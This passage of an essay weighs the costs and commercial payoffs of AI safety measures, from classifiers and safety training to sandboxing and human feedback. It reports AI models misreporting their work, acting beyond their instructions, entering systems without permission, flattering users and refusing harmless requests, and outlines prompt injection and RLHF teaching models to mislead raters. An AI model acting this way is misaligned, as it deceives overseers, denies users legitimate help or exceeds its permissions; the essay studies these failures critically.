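| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

If the older system added 23.7 percent to the cost of running Claude, the newer one, at 3.5 percent of that, would add about 0.8 percent. This fits the roughly 1 percent reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. So the computing cost fell by more than nine-tenths in about a year, and the system apparently became harder to break. The cost figures are more reliable than the safety ranking, because the last two rows rest on five weaknesses in 569,000 attempts and one in 198,000.

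Refusals fell by about a third when the new system's rate of 0.05 percent is compared with the 0.073 percent that Cunningham and colleagues measured for a version of the older design on real traffic. Anthropic reports a drop of 87 percent because it starts from a rate of 0.38 percent. The final system also refuses slightly more often than the two designs before it, so some of the last saving in computing left users slightly worse off.

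A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for one group. In tests, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, and it carries 55 percent of the weight in the final decision on suspicious exchanges. Suppose, for illustration, that chemists and biologists send 1 percent of all requests and receive all of the refusals. If the overall refusal rate were 0.05 percent, one in twenty of their requests would be refused. A company that sells to pharmaceutical laboratories would notice those refusals long before it noticed the cost of computing.

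### Capability lost to safety training

Safety training changes the model itself, unlike a classifier that runs alongside it, and can make the model worse at other things. This effect has been large in some reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how safety training affects s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, then tested it on three sets of hard mathematics and science problems and on 1,000 harmful questions it had not seen. They tried two kinds of training example: SafeChain, which has a long chain of reasoning before the response, and DirectRefusal, which has a short fixed thought before a refusal.

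| Stage | Problems solved | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

SafeChain lowered the model's accuracy by 7 points and DirectRefusal lowered it by 31. DirectRefusal's short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but they left the model worse at solving problems than it was before it learned to reason, and no company could sell such a model. For each point removed from the harmful-answer rate, DirectRefusal reduced accuracy by about half a point and SafeChain by about a quarter of a point.

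Someone who compared only training time would have chosen DirectRefusal, because its run took ten minutes on eight GPUs and SafeChain's took fifteen.

The loss was smaller on another model, which DeepSeek had built by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output). SafeChain lowered that model's score on a graduate-level science test by only 1 point. The SafeChain examples came from a closely related DeepSeek model, and the researchers guessed that familiar-looking examples do less damage. The training also improved safety less on this model, cutting harmful answers only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent.

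Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the guess on a smaller model from the same family. They asked the model to put each safety example into its own words, threw out rewrites that rambled or talked about the task itself, and trained it on the rest. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal cut average accuracy from 57.8 to 18.5 percent. Training on the rewritten examples cut it only to 48.7 percent, avoiding about three-quarters of the loss. The share of safe responses was 96.3 percent, compared with 99.5 percent after ordinary training.

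The same method helped much less with STAR-1, a different set of safety examples. Average accuracy rose from 40.7 to 44.1 percent, but the score on a broad test covering 14 subjects fell from 11.0 to 7.6, compared with 28.7 for the untrained model. A customer with varied questions would have been worse off after the repair, despite the higher average.

By late 2026, researchers could keep the reasoning scores almost intact. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train a model on safety and reasoning at the same time. At each step, one calculation gives the change to the model's parameters that would make it safer, g_s, and another gives the change that would make it reason better, g_r. If the two conflict (their product g_s · g_r is negative), the method removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

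g_s′ = g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2), the dot product is −1 and the corrected change is (0, 2). The model still moves 2 in the safe direction and no longer moves backwards in reasoning. The guarantee holds only approximately, for small steps, but on a 7-billion-parameter model the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8 while average general ability fell only from 65.5 to 64.8.

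Sun and colleagues also tested harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. With the method, the average share refused rose from 4.7 to 22.3 percent, and on the hardest of the three question sets it rose from 8 to 39 percent. This was after training meant to prevent such refusals, without which the average was 47.7 percent. These are trick questions, so refusals in ordinary use would be far rarer, and the rates can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05 percent. But nurses asking about overdoses and security engineers asking about malware send questions like these every day. Reasoning scores alone would suggest that the method doesn't make the model less useful.

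### Engineering work, and fitting the pipeline

A measure can also fail because it is too much trouble to build. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it improved. Most of that cost doesn't depend on model size, so it becomes a smaller share of the budget as models grow.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tests a measure that needs hardly any new machinery. Models learn about AI partly from stories and articles in which AI systems lie and seize power. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for some of them made about 1 percent of the training text synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. The model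 trained without the added documents chose the bad action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with them. On scenarios the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent.

The effect partly survived later training. After every model had gone through the same standard safety training and been told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose badly 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the other model. These are multiple-choice answers from small models, so they are weak evidence of what a powerful system would do when acting on its own.

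Tice and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to adopt techniques with a low safety tax, in which they include difficulty of implementation. Their technique only adds text to the existing training data and needs no new algorithm or model design. Adding the text only in the last 1 percent of training gave a bad-choice rate of 15.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent when it was included throughout. A developer can therefore try the technique on an existing model without repeating the full training run, which took about 20,000 hours of high-end chip time in this study. The claim about adoption is plausible, but the study did not test it. Testing it would require recording which techniques companies adopted.

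The average loss on seven tests of general ability was 2 to 4 points, which the researchers call minimal, but some tests showed much larger losses. When the documents were included throughout training, scores fell by 11 points on both an elementary science test and a test of everyday physical reasoning. Adding the documents late in training avoided most of that loss, but the score on the broad knowledge test then fell by 6 points. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

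AI systems can also do some of the engineering. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in small models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use and ran for up to 48 hours, so a team cost at most $960, plus chip rental. Human researchers earned $150 an hour and could each spend eight hours devising a method, for a total of $1,200. On the seven faults for which humans offered ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one, though the humans had no chance to test and revise theirs.

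In a trial closer to real production, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, using just over 2,000 training examples. Anthropic's full process closed 72 percent of the gap in the released model.

If this holds up, the development tax could become the easiest of the three to cut. But the agents' methods had to pass only a few checks of general ability (in the main study, one test each of broad knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions), and Anthropic acknowledges that accepted methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured. An agent that can try 150 methods will also find ones that damage abilities the tests don't cover.

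### Count the days

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases entering government websites without permission.

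Tests of accuracy and computing cost don't measure the cost of delay, which is easy to leave out because it appears on no invoice but can be much larger than the costs that do. In an invented example, a model costs $1 billion a year to run and earns $5 million a day more than the one it replaces. A classifier that adds 1 percent to the computing costs $10 million a year. Four extra weeks of testing before release cost $140 million in lost earnings. An engineer who spent a year halving the classifier's computing would save $5 million a year, which is what the company would gain by finishing the tests one day sooner.

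Safety work can delay research as well as releases. When OpenAI tightened security around its research computing, staff reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes first. A laboratory that had isolated those workloads from the start would still have had to do the isolation work, but it would have avoided the delay.

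Leike describes the usual way to cut delay, which is to build the tools once and reuse them. OpenAI needed about nine months to collect data for GPT-3, train it on human feedback and evaluate it. By the time he wrote, reusing code and data had cut this to about three months for a good model. He warned that the saving won't last, because at some point models will do work that people can't easily judge, and aligning them will take methods that nobody has yet built into a pipeline. A company that plans its release dates around the old methods will face the delay when its models are most capable.

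### Take the effort away from users

Some measures, such as encrypted email, take little effort from the company but a great deal from users. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar studied PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email with a graphical interface that was attractive for its time. They gave 12 experienced email users 90 minutes each to act as political campaign staff and send the campaign's plans securely to colleagues.

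Only four participants signed and encrypted a message correctly. Three accidentally sent the secret in plain text. Two noticed at once, but the third seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it. The main difficulty was understanding how PGP uses keys. Each person has a public key, which others use to lock messages to that person, and a private key, which unlocks them. Many participants locked the message with their own public key, so their colleagues could not have opened it.

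Twelve people is a tiny sample, but the result matches what happened outside the laboratory, where encrypted email remained a tool for specialists. The software was available and cheap. The burden was learning a concept that most people had no other reason to learn, and everyone they corresponded with had to learn it too.

WhatsApp removed that work for its users. In April 2016 it finished switching on end-to-end encryption, under which only the sender and recipient can read a message, for all of its more than one billion users. Its engineers did the work once, by having the app create and exchange the keys itself, and users only had to install an update. Free, automatic certificates similarly spared website owners most of the work of encrypting their pages.

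A measure that is on by default can still leave some parts up to the user. WhatsApp's encryption did not at first cover the backups that people kept with cloud services, and when the company added encrypted backups in 2021, users had to turn them on. Anyone judging such a measure should ask which parts those are, because most people will skip them.

Login security followed the same pattern. Two-step login requires a second proof of identity, such as a tap on a phone, as well as a password. Google introduced it in 2011, and in 2018 one of its engineers said that fewer than 10 percent of active accounts used it. In late 2021 Google began enrolling people automatically. By February 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million accounts, and it reported that attackers were taking over half as many of them as before.

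The figure comes from Google, which started with accounts that already had a backup way of signing in, so these users were probably the easiest to switch. They also still have to complete the extra step. If it takes ten seconds twice a month, each person spends four minutes a year on it, or ten million hours a year across 150 million accounts. People accept this because each of them spends so little time and never has to decide to start, which had been the hard part.

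AI developers can use the same approach. A classifier that runs on every conversation needs nothing from the user. A safeguard is closer to PGP if it depends on each business customer writing its own rules, or on a busy programmer reading every permission request before approving it.

### Cheap measures with the same weaknesses

A developer that cuts costs hard enough will end up with safeguards it is willing to use, but they may not be the right ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) lists seven conditions that could defeat an alignment technique. Unwillingness or inability to pay the safety tax is only one of them, and others include technical problems such as AI systems that fake good behaviour. The paper's extreme example of the tax problem is a rule that nobody may build anything better than the AI of 2010. It would prevent catastrophe if everyone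 followed it, but hardly anyone would.

They then judged seven techniques against all seven conditions. Only two clearly fail because of cost. Iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easy pieces for weaker AIs, has very high labour costs. Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain the world but do not act in it, would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Cost is an open question for a third, debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge.

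The techniques that are easy to adopt do badly on the rest of the list. Human feedback, feedback from other AIs, and supervision of a strong model by a weaker one all fit today's training pipeline, but each is vulnerable to at least five of the six other conditions. The two techniques that are hard to adopt are each clearly vulnerable to at most one. The ratings are the judgement of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory, and other experts would give some different ratings. But the pattern makes sense, because techniques that fit the same pipeline inherit its faults.

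Using many weak safeguards helps less if they tend to fail together. In Dung and Mai's example, ten safeguards each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the ten are no better than one. A company that adopts only cheap safeguards may be much closer to the second case than their number suggests.

Developers who don't have to compete may still adopt an expensive technique. Dung and Mai suggest publicly funded projects. Leike makes a similar point about using AI to do alignment research, which doesn't have to compete for customers. If that research would cost 1 percent of a new model's budget without the technique, a 1,000 percent increase raises it only to 11 percent.

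For companies that do compete, Dung and Mai favour combining debate with representation engineering, which finds and adjusts the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. They put both in the middle range of cost, and each covers most of the other's weaknesses. Representation engineering is already cheap. Debate is harder, since Dung and Mai knew of no leading model trained with it, and its cost will depend on whether AI judges can replace most of the human ones.

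## Find a benefit the adopter keeps

A company has no reason to adopt a measure just because it is free. The two rival firms in the earlier example would both have skipped their safety tests even if testing had been free. But some measures bring a benefit that the adopter can keep, and companies adopt them for the same reasons they adopt any other good tool.

By the strict definition, an alignment windfall must raise the developer's profits within three to twelve months. People who want to look for windfalls start from the way startups choose, which is to try many ideas, drop any that don't make money within a month or two, and treat an alignment tax as waste to cut. But a startup can choose only among the options it knows about. Startups rarely plan far ahead, companies keep their discoveries secret, and academics, who would publish theirs, often can't afford the computing they need. So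 a profitable safety measure can go unused because nobody with a product has tried it.

If this is right, outsiders can change what companies do in two ways. They can change companies' incentives through regulation, customers who care about safety, or engineers who prefer to work for careful firms. They can also find a safety measure that already benefits companies and show them that it does. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, is an example of the second. Its software splits a research question into small steps, modelled on how scientists review a body of studies, so that a person can check each one. This makes the system easier to supervise, and researchers whose reputations depend on its answers have a reason to pay for that.

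AE Studio, a company that funds and does alignment research, makes a bolder version of the case in *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*. Solar panels cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and less than $0.30 now, so even people who don't care about the climate buy them. AE Studio expects alignment to change in the same way, from something expensive done on principle to something companies need to compete. Its *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, written for conservative readers, compares alignment to the F-16, a light fighter that military leaders at first dismissed.

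The solar comparison supports subsidies at least as well as it supports the market, because governments paid for research and guaranteed sales for decades before solar became cheap. AE Studio accepts this and asks for computing credits, grants and preferential contracts for firms that use good alignment methods. One reader of the essay replied that companies would relabel ordinary product work as safety to claim the money, and asked whether officials could tell the difference.

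The essay's evidence shows how hard that would be. The essay lists ten research results in which an alignment method improved performance, but five of the methods mainly improve skills that companies would work on anyway, such as mathematics, planning or answering questions from documents. A sixth reduces the loss of ability caused by human-feedback training, which is evidence that the tax exists. Four measures that companies have used at scale make a better test.

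### Training on human feedback

OpenAI showed the commercial value of human feedback with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers adjusted the first model by trial and error towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

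The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The extra training used less than 2 percent as much computing as training GPT-3 had. Contractors and staff added to the cost, but the extra training would still have been well worth the money to a company with no interest in safety.

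OpenAI made these models the default for its business customers in January 2022, and in November it released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way. Its rivals adopted the method too because, as *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* points out, they could not compete without it. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that training with human feedback made their small models worse at many tasks but improved their larger ones, at least on questions asked without worked examples.

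InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 at first on several standard tests of reading and translation, and the researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text into the last stage of training. When prompted to be respectful, it produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but when prompted to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it had become better at following instructions.

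### A file format that can't run code

A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, and for years most people shared models in pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file is a set of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call any function on the computer, so opening a stranger's model may run the stranger's code. In early 2024 the security firm JFrog reported finding about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

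Hugging Face had introduced an alternative format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is plain text listing the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The file contains no instructions, so opening it can't start a program.

The simple layout also makes loading faster, because the computer can map the file directly into memory instead of unpacking and copying it. In a test in Hugging Face's documentation, the small model GPT-2 loaded onto an ordinary processor in 0.004 seconds, compared with 0.31 seconds from pickle. Part of that difference is only postponed work, because the computer doesn't read a mapped file until a program needs the numbers. Loading onto a graphics chip, which is closer to real use, was about twice as fast as with pickle. The gain was larger for BLOOM, an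 open model with 176 billion parameters, which Hugging Face reported loading across eight chips in 45 seconds instead of ten minutes. An engineer who restarts such a model ten times a day saves about an hour and a half.

That engineer doesn't need to care about security to switch, and the switch also protects everyone who later downloads the file. In 2023 Hugging Face made safetensors the default format for saving models in its widely used Transformers library. The protection is limited, though, because some models come with extra Python code that users must agree to run, and a model trained to behave badly will still do so after loading safely.

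### A safer programming language

Many of the worst security flaws in software are memory flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. An attacker can sometimes use one to take over a phone. C and C++, the traditional languages for writing operating systems, leave it to the programmer to avoid these flaws. Rust, a newer language, has rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory and when. Its compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, refuses to build most code that breaks those rules.

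Google adopted the programming language Rust for Android to improve security. Android's memory flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). In 2025, memory flaws made up less than a fifth of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70 percent. Rust explains only part of the drop, because Google also writes much of Android in Java and Kotlin, which prevent most of the same flaws.

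The gain in speed surprised Google. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of Google's programmers:

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions before reviewers accept a change | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Medium and large changes that engineers later had to withdraw | About a quarter as many |

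The last row probably matters most. Withdrawing a faulty change can force a new build of the whole system, an inquiry into what went wrong and a wait for other teams. The compiler catches many such mistakes while the programmer is still writing the code, when they are easiest to fix. Google saves that work whether or not an attacker would have found the flaw, so it can see a benefit, which is usually hard with prevention.

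The projects weren't randomly assigned to languages, and teams may have chosen Rust for work that suited it. Vander Stoep's most striking figure, a thousandfold fall in the density of memory flaws, rests on a single near-miss in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Google's older C and C++. The ratio would still be about a thousand if five flaws had turned up instead of one. The age of the C and C++ code is a bigger concern than chance, since researchers have had many more years to find flaws in it.

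Rust also supports the claim that companies overlook windfalls. Google wrote very little of Android in Rust from 2020 to 2022, and the saving in review time became large only in 2024. Vander Stoep guesses that the team's growing expertise explains the increase. A company that wanted a return within twelve months would have given up before the benefit appeared. Google found it because it had already decided to pay for security, and other companies can now adopt Rust with Google's results as evidence.

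### Fewer interruptions for programmers

A coding agent is an AI system that writes programs and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It can delete files by mistake. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or document for the agent to read and obey, which is called prompt injection. The obvious safeguard is to ask the programmer before each risky command, but programmers who see a hundred such questions a day stop reading them, a problem vendors call approval fatigue.

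A sandbox replaces most permission requests with a boundary. The agent can work freely inside it and has to ask if a command needs something outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for the company's agent, Claude Code, that lets it change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. Both limits are needed, because an agent with open internet access could send out the passwords it finds, and an agent that could alter any file could tamper with the system and remove the limits on its own connection.

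In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent. A programmer who used to see 100 prompts a day and spent ten seconds on each would save 14 minutes a day. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor, a rival coding tool, stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones, and that a third of requests on supported systems run in the sandbox. The two percentages measure different things, and each company was describing its own product, but the two competitors built the same safeguard within months of each other, which suggests the benefit is real.

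Sandboxing took a good deal of engineering. Ordinary programming commands often need unexpected permissions, so a crude sandbox breaks the agent's work. Cursor also had to build different versions for different operating systems. Its agents kept retrying blocked commands until the engineers changed the error messages to show which restriction was responsible. According to Anthropic's documentation, isolation limits the damage from a breach but doesn't eliminate the risk, because an agent with any internet access can still leak whatever it can read.

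A sandbox saves time for a programmer who used to approve every command by hand, but it adds interruptions for one who had switched the checks off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Users who did see prompts approved 97 percent of them, but they rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans, so they could pay attention when the question seemed worth it.

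Anthropic's later answer was auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks any it flags as dangerous. In August 2026 the company made this the default on its individual and small-team plans and stopped charging those customers for the extra computing. Business users who had adopted it were completing about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). Those users chose to adopt it, so some may already have been more productive. Still, managers who hear that figure will probably turn on auto mode even if they haven't considered prompt injection.

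### Customers pay for what they notice

In all four cases the adopter could notice the benefit in its own work. Many faults in AI systems are harder to notice, and OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows how customers' wishes can conflict with safety. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model acted without permission, was more deceptive than its predecessor, and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done.

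The persistence that caused some of the trouble was also a selling point. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's Saachi Jain on the need to find a line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness", which means giving up when a task gets hard. Customers notice laziness immediately because the work comes back unfinished, but they notice that an agent exceeded its instructions only if something breaks, and they may never notice that it misreported what it did. So customers would probably have rewarded GPT-6.1 Astra for its persistence, at least for a while.

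OpenAI stopped the release because of its own test results, the day before its annual developer conference and while it was competing fiercely with Anthropic. This is evidence that companies sometimes accept an alignment tax voluntarily. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons. Its internal agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer, and another public failure would have hurt its business.

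A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model's documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely. According to the safety document OpenAI published with it, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Customers can check whether a spreadsheet has the right columns much more easily than they can tell what a report left out. One release is too little to establish a pattern, but this is the result to expect if customers reward only what they see.

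Companies do think alignment sells. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* quotes OpenAI describing GPT-6 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Customers can test a model's intelligence on their own work far more easily than its alignment.

Flattery is worse, because customers notice it and like it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people in all. In one, participants discussed one of their own real quarrels with a model. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better, trusted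 it more and were more willing to use it again, though people may not come back as often as they expect to. But a company that trained its model on such ratings would teach it to flatter.

OpenAI had already made a mistake of this kind. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the chatbot was praising almost anything users wrote. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. Public mockery led OpenAI to fix this extreme case, but a mildly flattering model would have drawn no mockery and might have kept its users longer.

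### Can the adopter take the benefit and leave the safety?

Critics of the windfall idea object that it confuses a technique with a use of it. Human-feedback training makes a model more useful and can make it safer, but both effects depend on what the raters reward. If a company told its raters to ignore harm and reward only helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as useful, and some customers would prefer it because it refused less. On this view, the technique is a windfall, but using it safely still puts the company at a small disadvantage. Similarly, when an agent thinks through a plan before acting, checking whether the plan will work is worth the time, but also checking whether it will hurt anyone takes a little longer.

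Suppose that human feedback adds 30 to a model's value and that training it to refuse dangerous requests takes away 2. Doing both is worth 28 more than doing neither, so a developer with only those two options would do both. But the developer can also use human feedback without the refusal training and keep the full 30. Market incentives will therefore spread human feedback but not refusals, which need some other support, such as fear of scandal or a law.

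Defenders reasonably reply that once a company has built the training pipeline for its own reasons, adding safety costs 2, whereas building a separate safety process from nothing might cost far more. They also say that the best windfalls would be techniques that can't work without the safety part. So anyone proposing a safety measure should ask whether an adopter could remove the safety part and keep the benefit.

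| Measure | What the adopter keeps | Can it have that without the safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Answers that customers prefer | Yes, by rewarding only helpfulness |
| Safetensors | Faster loading | Hardly, since the plain layout produces both |
| Rust | Fewer withdrawn changes, quicker reviews | Hardly, since the compiler's checks produce much of the gain |
| Sandboxing | Fewer interruptions | Yes, by switching the checks off |

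The measures in the second and third rows should keep spreading without help. The other two need someone to defend the safe version, as Anthropic did by making the checked mode as convenient as the unchecked one and then making it the default.

Critics also distinguish between how much ability models lose on average from a safety technique and how much harder it is to build a safe powerful AI than a dangerous one. A technique can make today's models both safer and more capable without narrowing that gap in difficulty. AE Studio concedes that its examples are very unlikely to be enough for systems much more intelligent than people.

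### Faults that training hides

Training on human feedback teaches a model to avoid behaviour that people recognise as bad. A model could satisfy that training by behaving well, or by behaving badly in ways that people miss. Some critics conclude that the method is worse than nothing, because it removes the warning signs the developer would have seen and makes the product valuable enough to speed up the whole industry.

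*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives experimental evidence of this hiding. People with limited time judged models' answers before and after the models were trained on human feedback. The training made the models better at persuading the judges but no better at the tasks. The judges' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems. The models were small by current standards and the judges were hurried, but a person supervising a far more capable system will often be hurried too.

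One argument for human feedback is that without it, developers would still have built language models, but would have sold cruder ones that gave weapons advice to anyone who phrased the question properly. This seems right about misuse, because raters can see the fault and training suppresses it. The argument is much weaker for deception, because human feedback does little about faults that raters can't spot. A developer that adopts human feedback for its commercial benefit should therefore pay separately for tests that don't rely on a rater's impression, such as checking an agent's report against a log of what it did. Customers won't pay for those tests unless they learn to ask for them.

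### Safety spent on going faster

A company that becomes safer may then take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers cancelled out the benefit of compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously. Later studies mostly found a smaller effect, but AI developers have a stronger reason to speed up than most drivers do.

A small model with invented numbers shows how far this can go. A developer chooses a speed v, where 1 is today's pace. Speed could mean quicker releases, or agents that work longer without supervision. Each unit earns the developer $20 million. The chance of an accident is 0.1v²/k, where k is the quality of its safety technology, and an accident costs the developer $100 million. Its expected profit in millions of dollars is

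π = 20v − 100 × 0.1v²/k = 20v − 10v²/k

Profit is highest where a little more speed adds as much cost as revenue, at 20 = 20v/k, so the best speed is v = k. Suppose also that an accident costs outsiders $600 million and researchers then double k from 1 to 2.

| | Speed | Chance of an accident | Developer's expected profit | Outsiders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1 | 10% | $10 million | $60 million |
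| After it, same speed | 1 | 5% | $15 million | $30 million |
| After it, developer picks the speed | 2 | 20% | $20 million | $120 million |

The better technology halves the risk at any given speed, but the developer then doubles its speed, which leaves the risk at twice its original level. The developer's profit also doubles, so it is right to call the technology a windfall, but outsiders are worse off than before.

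The result depends on how quickly the value of extra speed falls. Suppose that at speed v, the earnings from one more unit of speed are proportional to v^(a−1). The accident risk at the developer's best speed is then proportional to k^(a/(2−a)). In the table a is 1, so every unit of speed is worth the same and doubling k doubles the risk. If a is 0, each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and doubling k makes the developer speed up by 41 percent, which leaves the risk unchanged. If a is −1, the value of extra speed falls faster still, and doubling k cuts the risk by about a fifth. Two companies racing to be first are probably closer to the first case than the last, because a small lead can win most of the customers.

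Making the developer pay for outsiders' losses would cut the risk to about 0.2 percent in this example, but doubling k would still double that risk. A speed limit would instead put the developer in the middle row of the table, where the improvement halves the risk and still raises profit by 50 percent. The public therefore gains more from a windfall when something else limits the developer's speed.

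The trade is already visible in coding agents, where the selling point of the sandbox and auto mode is that the agent can work longer without a human watching. That can still improve safety overall if the human was only clicking "approve". Android has been more cautious so far. Vander Stoep hopes that safer code might one day let Google "reclaim" some of the performance it gave up for security, but says that layered protections remain critical. In the near-miss with Rust, the flaw was impossible to exploit because one of those older layers, a memory allocator, puts guard pages around large blocks of memory.

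## Get past the stage when few have adopted it

The first engineer who switched to Safetensors benefited right away, because files loaded faster whatever anyone else did. Other measures help nobody until many people use them, just as the first person to buy a fax machine had nobody to fax. A safety measure of this kind can fail to spread even though everyone would be glad to have it once it was common.

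A short formula shows how this happens. Suppose an adopter gains a from the measure on its own, and up to b more from other people's use of it, in proportion to x, the share who have already adopted. If adopting costs c, it pays when

a + bx ≥ c

The critical mass is (c − a)/b, the value of x at which the two sides are equal. With a = 1, b = 10 and c = 4, it is 30 percent. When 20 percent have adopted, a newcomer would get 1 + 2 = 3 for a cost of 4, so they don't adopt. When 40 percent have adopted, a newcomer would get 5, so they adopt, which slightly raises the benefit for the next person. If everybody adopted, each would be 7 better off, but nobody has a reason to adopt first.

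When adoption has a critical mass, people want to adopt once enough others have, so a temporary push can be enough. In the earlier example, though, each of the two rival firms did better by releasing at once even if the other tested, so any rule that made them test would have to stay in force.

A smaller push is also enough if the cost falls or the gains rise first. Halving the cost to 2 or raising the private gain from 1 to 3 lowers the critical mass from 30 percent to 10 percent, while doubling b lowers it only to 15 percent. If a is at least as large as c, there is no critical mass. If c is larger than a + b, the measure is never worth adopting, however many people adopt it.

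Real adopters differ, which can help a measure spread. Take 100 firms with the same b and c, and suppose ten have a private gain of 4, ten have 3 and the other eighty have 2. The first ten adopt at once. That brings x to 10 percent, which is enough for the second ten to adopt, and 20 percent is enough for everyone else. But if the second ten had a private gain of 2.5, adoption would stop at 10 percent, although the average gain would fall only from 2.3 to 2.25. An advocate should therefore find out who would adopt second and third, not only who would adopt first.

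### When the first adopter has to cut people off

Some security measures are even harder to get started. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, explain the problem for authentication, which lets recipients check who sent a message. Suppose Bob can check signatures on email, and an unsigned message arrives that seems to come from Alice. It is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but probably genuine if she has never heard of signatures. Bob can't tell which, so he must either accept unsigned mail, which gives him no protection, or reject it and lose mail from everyone who doesn't sign.

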